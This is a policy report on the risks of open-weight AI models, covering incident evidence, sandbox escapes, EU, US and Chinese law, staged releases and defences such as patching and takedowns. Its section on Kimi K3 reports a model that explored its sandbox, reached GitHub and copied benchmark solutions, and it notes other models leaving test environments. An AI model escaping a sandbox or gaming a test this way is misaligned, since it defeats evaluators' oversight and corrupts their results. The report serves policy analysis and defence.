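Martin does not name a model or say how many attacks used a downloaded one. Defenders can recognise a framework because it currently tries one weakness after another, which is easy to notice on a network. But if the same framework can run on either an open model or resold access to a closed one, defenders cannot tell from the framework alone which kind of model the attacker used.

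The NCSC handles incidents, so its account is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it is weak evidence of how much those models help them. The centre said attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that the frameworks' tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. It said the main changes were in speed, persistence and cost, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

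### The reported escape of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly escaped from a test environment in early August 2026. The American company Frontier Security ran the test using free software from UK AISI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The software placed the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off most of the internet.

According to Frontier's own report, relayed in Paganini's *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026), K3 explored its network connection and found that it could still reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It downloaded the official files for the test and read the solutions. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) reports that GitHub was on a list of permitted sites so that the test machine could install software. Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper. K3 did not attack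 any outside system.

Nobody had to trace the model in this case, because Frontier had chosen it and could see its commands. Frontier and UK AISI disagree about the cause. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said K3 lacked guardrails that other advanced models usually have. UK AISI called Frontier's account inaccurate and irresponsible and said testers must configure the software for their own needs (衡宇, 2026, *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*). Frontier replied that it had used the default settings.

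Both the model and the set-up probably contributed. K3 took answers it was supposed to work out itself, which is a real flaw in a model that people might trust with important tasks. But "escape" is a strong word for using an ordinary command to visit a permitted site. Frontier warned that other capable models with the same access would probably do the same, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. That seems to conflict with Singer's claim that K3 is unusually unrestrained. Someone could settle this by running several models in the same sandbox and counting how many take the answers.

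MacCarthy cites the episode as proof that open models can misbehave in the same way as closed ones. The episode supports that claim, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also left test environments that summer. But Frontier's test does not show how often K3 misbehaves this way in ordinary use.

Incidents are harder to investigate when people can download the model. 衡宇 reports that, in response to the closed-model cases, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Moonshot cannot do this for tests that other people run on downloaded copies of K3.

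### Why the counts mislead

An incident caused by an open model has to pass several hurdles before it appears correctly in a database:

correct reports = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as AI × share with the model recovered × share traced to its parent × share reported

Suppose attackers use open models in 1,000 attacks and victims notice 500 of them. Suppose investigators then recognise the use of AI in 200 of those, recover the model in 20 and trace it in 10. If they report half of the traced cases, the database would contain five correct reports.

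Suppose attackers also use closed models in 1,000 attacks, and the developers detect 20% of these in their logs and report half of what they detect, producing 100 reports. Closed models would appear to be 20 times as dangerous, although both kinds were used in the same number of attacks. These percentages are invented, but real incident counts are biased in the same way. Mishcon de Reya warns that Anthropic's figures cover only misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

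Other errors inflate the count. At least six news outlets covered the K3 test (e.g. Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI to write entries from the news, covers the test in at least two entries. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (OECD, 2026) places the test in the UK, apparently because the software came from there. Three days later, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (OECD, 2026) grouped K3 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and described the group as having broken into Hugging Face and other services. A reader could easily conclude that K3 had attacked someone. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official views.

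*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) covered the NCSC's warning on the same day as Martin did, so a carelessly compiled database might also count that warning twice. The NCSC's post summarises many separate attacks, and a database that recorded it as one event would undercount them.

An accurate count would still not give a rate, because nobody knows how much people use each open model:

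incident rate = number of incidents ÷ total use

Comparing attack rates between models requires knowing how much each model is used. If a database lists ten attacks with one model and five with another, but people use the first 20 times as much, its rate of attacks per use is a tenth of the second's. Downloads are a poor substitute for total use, because a cloud company might download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated testing system might download the same file every night.

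For now, incident databases are useful for learning how things go wrong and whom to warn. They can't show whether open models cause more harm than closed ones, and a lack of reports about a particular open model is very weak evidence that it is safe.

### How to get better evidence

Hosting platforms could do the most to make derivatives traceable to their source models again. They could ask every uploader to name the parent model and check the answer by comparing the weights. When someone reported a flaw, the platforms could use these records to notify the makers of related models. Some people would post their models elsewhere to avoid this, but many derivatives come from people with no reason to hide the source, and users of those models would get the warning.

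Investigators could preserve any model files they find and record each file's fingerprint, even if they don't recognise the model. If another agency later found the same file, the two could connect their cases. National cyber agencies could also add questions to their existing forms about which model the attacker used and how the victim knows. A shared reference number for each event would reduce duplicate reports.

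Chinese developers need to take part in reporting too. According to Tse and colleagues, the standards body TC260 recommends that open-model developers and their communities work more closely on rules for disclosing risks. Whatever governments agree, it would be a practical start if one Chinese developer accepted FLARE-AI's reports.

Total use is harder to measure. Cloud companies that sell access to open models could publish how much text each model processes, and surveys could ask businesses which models they run themselves. Neither source would cover criminals, but together they would give a rough figure for legitimate use, which is enough to estimate how often accidents happen.

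For attacks, officials could borrow a method that epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported. They compare two separate lists and see how far they overlap:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

Suppose a cyber agency knows of 40 attacks involving open models, insurers know of 30, and six appear on both lists. The agency's list includes a fifth of the insurers' cases, so its 40 are probably about a fifth of all such attacks. That would make the total about 200, of which the two lists together include only 64.

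The estimate is reliable only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. In practice, both lists would tend to include the most noticeable attacks, so the true total would probably be higher than 200. Both would also miss any attack in which nobody realised the intruder had used a model.

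## Which open models the present laws cover

Reporting to FLARE-AI is voluntary, but some developers of open models now have a legal duty to assess their models and report serious incidents. The European Union and California already impose such duties, and New York and Illinois will follow from January 2027. China mainly regulates the services that companies build on models. None of these laws exempts the most capable models just because anyone can download them. Whether a law applies usually depends on how much computing power was used to train the model and, in the American states, often also on the developer's revenue.

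### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. This threshold is low, since training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations.

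The company that puts such a model on the European market, which the Act calls the provider, must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

Providers of open-source models are partly exempt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they don't have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because the weights don't show what the developer trained on.

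The relief applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model for free. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has many users. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says that a developer also loses the relief if it collects personal data in return for access, unless it does so strictly for security. The guidelines still allow a developer to verify users' identities or forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public, as long as these safety restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly.

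None of this relief applies to a model with "systemic risk", roughly one as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model isn't that advanced, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

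Those duties are close to the measures that supporters of early review want. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. It must protect the model against theft, which matters for an open model only until publication. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text of Article 55 reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

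The Act does not require a government test or an independent audit before release. The voluntary code of practice goes further. It asks signatories to give outside evaluators the "appropriate" access that Charnock and colleagues tried to define. It also sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it would have to do this for Muse Spark Open if that model counts as a systemic risk.

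Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line. This extension covers DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, released three days after the cut-off.

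### Recent changes to the European rules

The EU amended the Act in summer 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, which applied from 27 July, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53* keeps the relief for open-source models and the exception to that relief for models with systemic risk.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) says that open-source systems get no exemption from the EU AI Act's prohibitions. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban also covers providers of general-purpose generative AI who fail to put reasonable safeguards in place.

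The ban addresses a harm people already cause with modified open models, but it is unclear what counts as a reasonable safeguard when users can remove it. The law firm Paul, Weiss recommends filtering the training data and the model's inputs and outputs. Only the training-data filtering necessarily stays with the weights when someone downloads them.

### Who answers for a modified model

When a developer uploads a model to a platform like Hugging Face, the developer, rather than the platform, is the provider. This also applies to developers outside the EU if the upload makes the model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

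A developer can try to stay outside the Act by clearly prohibiting use of its model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. A small software firm could therefore become responsible for documenting a model it didn't train.

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is large. The guidelines set the line at one third of the computing used to train the original. A common rule of thumb shows how high that is:

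training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of tokens

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model, and the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token. A volunteer who wants to remove the model's refusals might train it on 10 million more tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, about four million times as many.

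The European Commission expects few modifiers to cross the threshold for now. This is deliberate, because it wants people to be able to adapt models without hiring lawyers. But the threshold is a poor guide to danger, since removing a model's refusals is one of the most harmful changes and also one of those that need the least compute. The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't foresee the effects of a very large modification. By the same reasoning, the provider can foresee the effects of small ones and should consider them in its own risk assessment. In practice that would mean worst-case testing, although the guidelines don't say so explicitly.

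### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

None of the three laws exempts open models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a public database, defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing the weights. Giving outsiders early access to evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can bring in a red team before it has to publish anything.

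| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Exemption for open models | None | None, though research at the state's universities is exempt | None |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
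| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Registration of large developers | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

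All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's version is close to California's because the state amended its law in March 2026 to align the two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The laws let developers choose the tests and the acceptable level of risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that the state's bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer could therefore comply by following a weak framework.

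Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. But California's penalty clause (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) and the main penalty clauses in the other two states cover only large developers, so a smaller developer that illegally fails to report an incident does not risk a fine under them.

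### The audit in Illinois

California and New York both considered compulsory audits. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of California's bill would have required them every year from 2030, but the final law omits them. New York's final law also omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as going significantly further than the other two states.

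The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check whether a large developer has followed its framework and met its disclosure duties. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the staff responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

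In this kind of audit, the auditor inspects the developer's practices and doesn't have to run the model. For example, the auditor could check whether Meta did worst-case testing before publishing weights, but only if Meta's framework had promised that testing.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bans fees that depend on the result, but the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract. There may also be few auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

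A developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. This clause is hard to apply to open models because the developer can't switch off a published model as it could a closed one, so nobody can say when deployment ends.

### Would anyone have to report the attack on the water company?

Suppose the September attack with a derivative of Alder's model made 12 people seriously ill and cost $30 million. Under the EU's definition, an event counts as a serious incident if it seriously harms someone's health. If the attack happened in Europe, Alder would have to report it once it learned that its model was involved.

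The American states would probably not require a report, even if Alder's model were large enough to be a frontier model. They define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A lower threshold applies to a few other events, but most of these involve a model that the developer still controls. One such event is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but the developer does not monitor downloaded copies.

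Another is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights, if someone is hurt as a result. Nobody needs authorisation to download an open model. But if Alder's licence forbids removing the refusals, a lawyer might argue that the derivative was an unauthorised modification, and the statutes don't settle whether it was.

All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when it has good reason to believe one has occurred. Alder has no logs, so the deadlines may never start, and the law gives it no particular reason to look for incidents.

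The states offer a partial remedy. California's portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, accepts confidential reports from the public as well as developers, and the other two laws call for something similar. The water company could therefore report the attack itself, but the state office only has to review developers' reports.

### The federal government

The American government has so far relied on voluntary testing, and officials initially left open models out. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying an advanced model.

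The state laws are designed to fit with future federal rules. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and Illinois can do so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. The three laws are nearly identical, which makes them easier for companies to follow. OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

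### China

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied since August 2023 to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They have no threshold for computing or revenue and no general exemption for open models. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but the measures set no specific deadline.

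The measures exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. Moonshot clearly has to follow them when it runs Kimi as a chatbot for Chinese users, but it is less clear whether publishing the weights for others to run counts as offering a service. Much of the assessments also concerns prohibited content, including political content, so a foreign government can learn little from a pass about whether the model can break into networks.

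The AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law unless a binding rule contains the same requirement. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the standards body that published the earlier versions, has recommended clearly defined prohibited uses and clearer security obligations for open models specifically. If regulators made those recommendations binding, the rules would cover many of the world's strongest open models, whereas no American state can be sure that its own rules would cover them.

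### Four developers compared

Four hypothetical developers show how differently the laws treat open models:

- A large American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns billions of dollars a year.
- Alder, an American start-up, trains its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and earns $40 million.
- A Chinese laboratory publishes one of the strongest open models but doesn't disclose how much computing it used.
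- A volunteer group removes the refusals from the large company's model and uploads the result.

All four make their models available worldwide.

| Developer | EU | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American company | Covered: must evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Covered: framework and incident reports, plus a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | Only if it offers a service to the public there |
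| Alder | Covered, with the same duties as the large company | Not covered | Only if it offers a service to the public there |
| Chinese laboratory | Covered, but **uncertain** whether the duties for systemic risk apply | **Uncertain**: depends on computing, revenue and how far the laws reach abroad | Covered for its own chatbot; **uncertain** for the weights alone |
| Volunteer group | Almost certainly not a provider | Probably not covered; **slightly uncertain** in Illinois | Only if it offers a service to the public there |

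Alder's position is the most surprising because it has the same duties in Europe as a company many times its size but none under its own country's frontier laws. It could still try to persuade the Commission that its model is less advanced than its training compute suggests.

The Chinese laboratory's duties depend on facts that outsiders can't see. Revenue can also be hard to judge because the states count a developer's affiliates. Alibaba's Qwen team belongs to a group with revenue far above $500 million, while an independent laboratory with an equally good model might fall below that threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model that New Yorkers download and run seems to fit that description, regardless of whether New York could enforce the law in Beijing.

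The volunteers publish the most dangerous of the four models and have almost no duties. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Illinois's looser definition could perhaps be read to include the original developer's computing, but it would be strange if a few hours of fine-tuning turned a hobbyist into a frontier developer.

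### The dispute over thresholds

Legislators use computing and revenue as thresholds because both are simple. A developer can estimate its computing before training starts, and so find out whether a law will apply. The thresholds also spare small companies, which is one of SB 53's stated aims. They are sensible for most open models, whose marginal risk is low.

The objection is that computing measures how much work went into a model, and people care about what comes out. The Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 is based, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

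6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. R1 needed some further training, but probably not nearly enough to close either gap. Casper and co-authors described R1 as close to the frontier when it appeared, and it was one of the most important open releases of 2025. Yet neither threshold would probably have covered it, though both were meant for the most capable models.

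Better training methods make this problem worse, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations. A company can also distil a large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability. A threshold that nobody updates can therefore miss dangerous models. It can also catch harmless ones, because more companies will cross it with ordinary models as computers get cheaper.

The revenue test looks at the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $900 million during 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. If it publishes a frontier model in the meantime, these laws don't require it to assess catastrophic risk before the release. This flaw matters particularly for open models, because a closed developer could still change its model once the duties began.

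California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. But that law could come too late for an open model that has already been released.

Duties could instead depend on what a model can do. That would catch a capable model trained with relatively little computing, like R1, but someone would have to test every model to find out which ones the law covers. The EU's compromise seems better than either extreme. It presumes that the duties apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, but the provider can challenge that presumption, and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the line. The American states have no power to designate models this way. They could add one, and use the results of cheap tests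 on published weights to decide when to apply it.

California has an early chance to improve its thresholds, because its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027. Before then, the department must consider the views of the open-source community and whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered. Anyone can count an open model's parameters in the published files, but outsiders can't see how much text the developer trained it on. Requiring developers to publish that number would let outsiders estimate the computing used in training, and would give developers almost no extra work.

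## What can be done after a test or a report shows danger

A law covering a dangerous open model achieves little unless someone can act on the test results and reports. Before the weights are public, the developer can delay the release, train the model further, widen access in stages or keep the model closed. Once the weights are public, most of the useful decisions are up to hosting platforms, cloud companies, governments and the people defending systems the model can attack.

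### Choices before release

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, learns in April that its model can help beginners attack water pumps. Alder can easily postpone the release, but the delay helps only if somebody uses the time to protect the pumps. Alder would have to tell the pump manufacturer, which would have to write a fix and get it to the water companies.

Further training is a difficult fix. Alder could train the model to refuse questions about pumps, but users can remove refusals. It could also try to remove the model's knowledge of pumps, a technique called unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the leading unlearning methods. Leaving the hazardous material out of the training data lasts longer, but Alder would have to repeat much of the training. It would then need to retest the model, because a significant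 change in training can make earlier results outdated.

Alder could also keep the model closed, at least for now. Thinking Machines points out that a model can become less risky as the defences around it improve. If the water companies replaced their old controllers over the next two years, Alder could publish the weights then.

### Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had trained the model on hacking tasks to make it better at finding flaws, so the company must have expected some improvement.

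Z.AI first let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company promised to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process" and to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.AI also added filters for risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. It would release the weights two weeks after launch, once it had done more safety evaluation (timetable from TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026).

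The stages overlapped. Van Weelie's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could use the model from launch day. The weights were still missing from Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). After the two weeks of evaluation, Z.AI published them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement.

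Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that this was apparently the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia AI is not neutral, since it later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, but the precedent is still useful.

Z.AI announced the release date before the evaluation had finished, which makes the two weeks before release look more like a waiting period than a test the model could fail. The model card lists scores on 16 benchmarks, but not what the partners found or what result would have stopped the release. The assessments by CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute came too late to affect the decision. Once the weights were public, anyone could run the model without the "trusted access" checks, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified it.

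The delay allowed time for some defensive work. Z.AI offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious.

### What evidence should allow each step

Thinking Machines has explained the purpose of each release stage more fully than Z.AI has. The first two columns below follow its account. The third is only a suggestion, because Thinking Machines has not published its criteria.

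| Stage | Purpose | What might justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders send requests to the model | Find weaknesses and fix them | Fixes for the serious flaws have reached most users |
| Vetted defenders train a copy on the company's machines | Build tools that detect and block attacks | The tools work against attacks by an independent red team |
| Vetted researchers examine the inside of the model | Learn how safeguards fail and what the model can do without them | Worst-case results fall below a limit set in advance |
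| The public uses a monitored service | Discover patterns of misuse | Defenders could cope with the same misuse if nobody were monitoring it |

Thinking Machines says it has not settled how uncertainty should affect these decisions, what changes in a model's ability or ease of use should halt the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Measuring readiness may be the hardest of these. Alder could ask water companies whether they have installed the new pump software, but they have no duty to answer, and some may not know.

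A serious attacker who knows that the weights will be public in two weeks can wait out the monitored stage, so seeing little misuse during that stage is weak evidence of what will happen afterwards. Keeping the release date secret, or making it depend on results, would give better evidence.

Thinking Machines wants each stage to move fast enough that what defenders learn stays relevant. If a stage is very slow, a rival may also publish an equivalent model in the meantime.

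### How much warning defenders get

Defenders can also prepare while open models catch up with closed ones, which UK AISI estimates takes four to seven months in hacking. Anthropic tried to use this time by restricting Mythos Preview to trusted organisations in April 2026. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months later.

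Whether that is enough depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose a fix is ready on the first day, and half of the remaining unprotected machines install it every eight weeks:

share still exposed = 0.5^(weeks ÷ 8)

If the number of exposed machines halves every eight weeks, 84% are still exposed after two weeks, the length of Z.AI's delay, and 18% after 20 weeks. The eight-week figure is an assumption, and patching usually slows down as only the most neglected machines remain. But a two-week delay does little to protect anything that people update slowly. It is more useful for giving a few large software companies time to find and fix flaws in their own products.

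Epoch AI's experiments with Firefox show that there may be little warning left once a fix exists. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry describe giving GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took no more than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing.

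The preparation cost much more, over $100,000. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which its maker, Mozilla, fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing. The researchers don't consider those failures strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better open models.

Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update late, as it explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Keeping the report private protects them less when a model can work out the bug from the fix.

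Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week and goes out with the next release, an attacker who needs two days would be ready before the update about 71% of the time. An attacker who needs 12 hours, as GLM-5.3 did in its fastest attempt, would be ready first about 93% of the time. Users are exposed for longer when a fix goes through a test version before release.

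Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Red teams and governments should likewise send warnings privately to whoever can write the fix, and the public notice should come with the update. A water company that updates its controllers once a year can't respond within days, so it needs other protection, such as taking the pumps off the internet.

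None of this shows that attackers are already doing the same. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out, which Lambert thinks weakens the case for bans (relayed by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*). The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because investigators rarely recover the model that an attacker used.

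### Repairs and takedowns

A corrected version of a model works best against accidental harm. A clinic whose model leaves allergies out of patients' summaries has good reason to install the new version, but an attacker will keep the old files. People who built derivatives would have to repeat their own changes on the new weights, and many hobbyists won't do that.

Hosting platforms can remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, with staff citing a project's licence to explain one takedown. Removal stops casual downloads and makes a model harder to find, but anyone who saved a copy still has it and can put it back online. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three that other people had trained further. Many of those downloads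 were probably repeats or automated.

Platforms often can't rely on a model's licence to restrict how it is used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 leading open models had permissive licences, which cannot forbid particular uses. Even when a licence does forbid them, the developer may not be able to enforce it, because it is unclear whether copyright law protects weights. Companies will probably comply anyway to avoid legal risk, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

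Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on each other's models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face. They traced about 134,000 descendants of 1,916 original models that had ethical restrictions on use, and checked whether the descendants' public documents still mentioned any restriction. The share that mentioned one halved about every 1.31 steps from the original model. PipeWizard, the hypothetical derivative used against the water company, is two steps from Alder's original, and only about a third of models at that distance would still mention a restriction.

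The researchers also measured how often the public record was clear enough to tell whether restrictions applied. The record was clear enough for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% of those seven steps away, although the share was above half at some steps in between.

The study is good evidence that restrictions disappear from view, but it did not measure whether people obeyed them. A criminal would ignore a restriction even if it were visible. The disappearance matters more for honest developers, who can't follow a rule they never see, and for platforms that need a reason to remove something.

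Xu and colleagues simulated two remedies. Copying the parent's licence automatically to each derivative worked only with nearly complete enforcement, because many families contain models with no stated licence to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked with moderate enforcement. Hugging Face could adopt the second rule without waiting for a law.

### Cloud providers and warnings

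Cloud companies have more influence over the use of the largest models, because many attackers would have to rent machines to run them. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, as much as 47 ordinary laptops have. A cloud company could check the identities of attackers who rent its machines and close their accounts. These measures would not affect attackers who own enough hardware or need only a smaller model.

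A provider also has to recognise the attack. Ament and colleagues described their Firefox work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. They triggered no safeguards at any provider, including Z.AI. Stricter filters would probably have blocked some legitimate security work too. Hugging Face had this problem with American models when it was under attack.

Warnings are the most useful of these measures against a determined attacker, because a repaired system resists attack whichever model the attacker uses. But a warning only helps if someone can make the repair. A browser company can fix a flaw in days, while a water company needs months. There may be no quick fix for a biological weapon, although companies that make custom DNA could screen orders for whatever the model has made easier.

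### Bans and export controls

MacCarthy thinks the American government could partly enforce a ban on a dangerous open model. People would need to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on machines rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are all subject to American law. The model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary businesses wouldn't use it. MacCarthy compares such a ban with laws against guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

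The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes. On this view, a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

The effect of banning a model depends on who is using it. A ban would help prevent accidents by stopping careless companies from connecting the model to their systems, and it would hinder amateur criminals who depend on a ready-made service. It would hardly affect the attackers people fear most, such as a state-backed group with a saved copy and its own machines.

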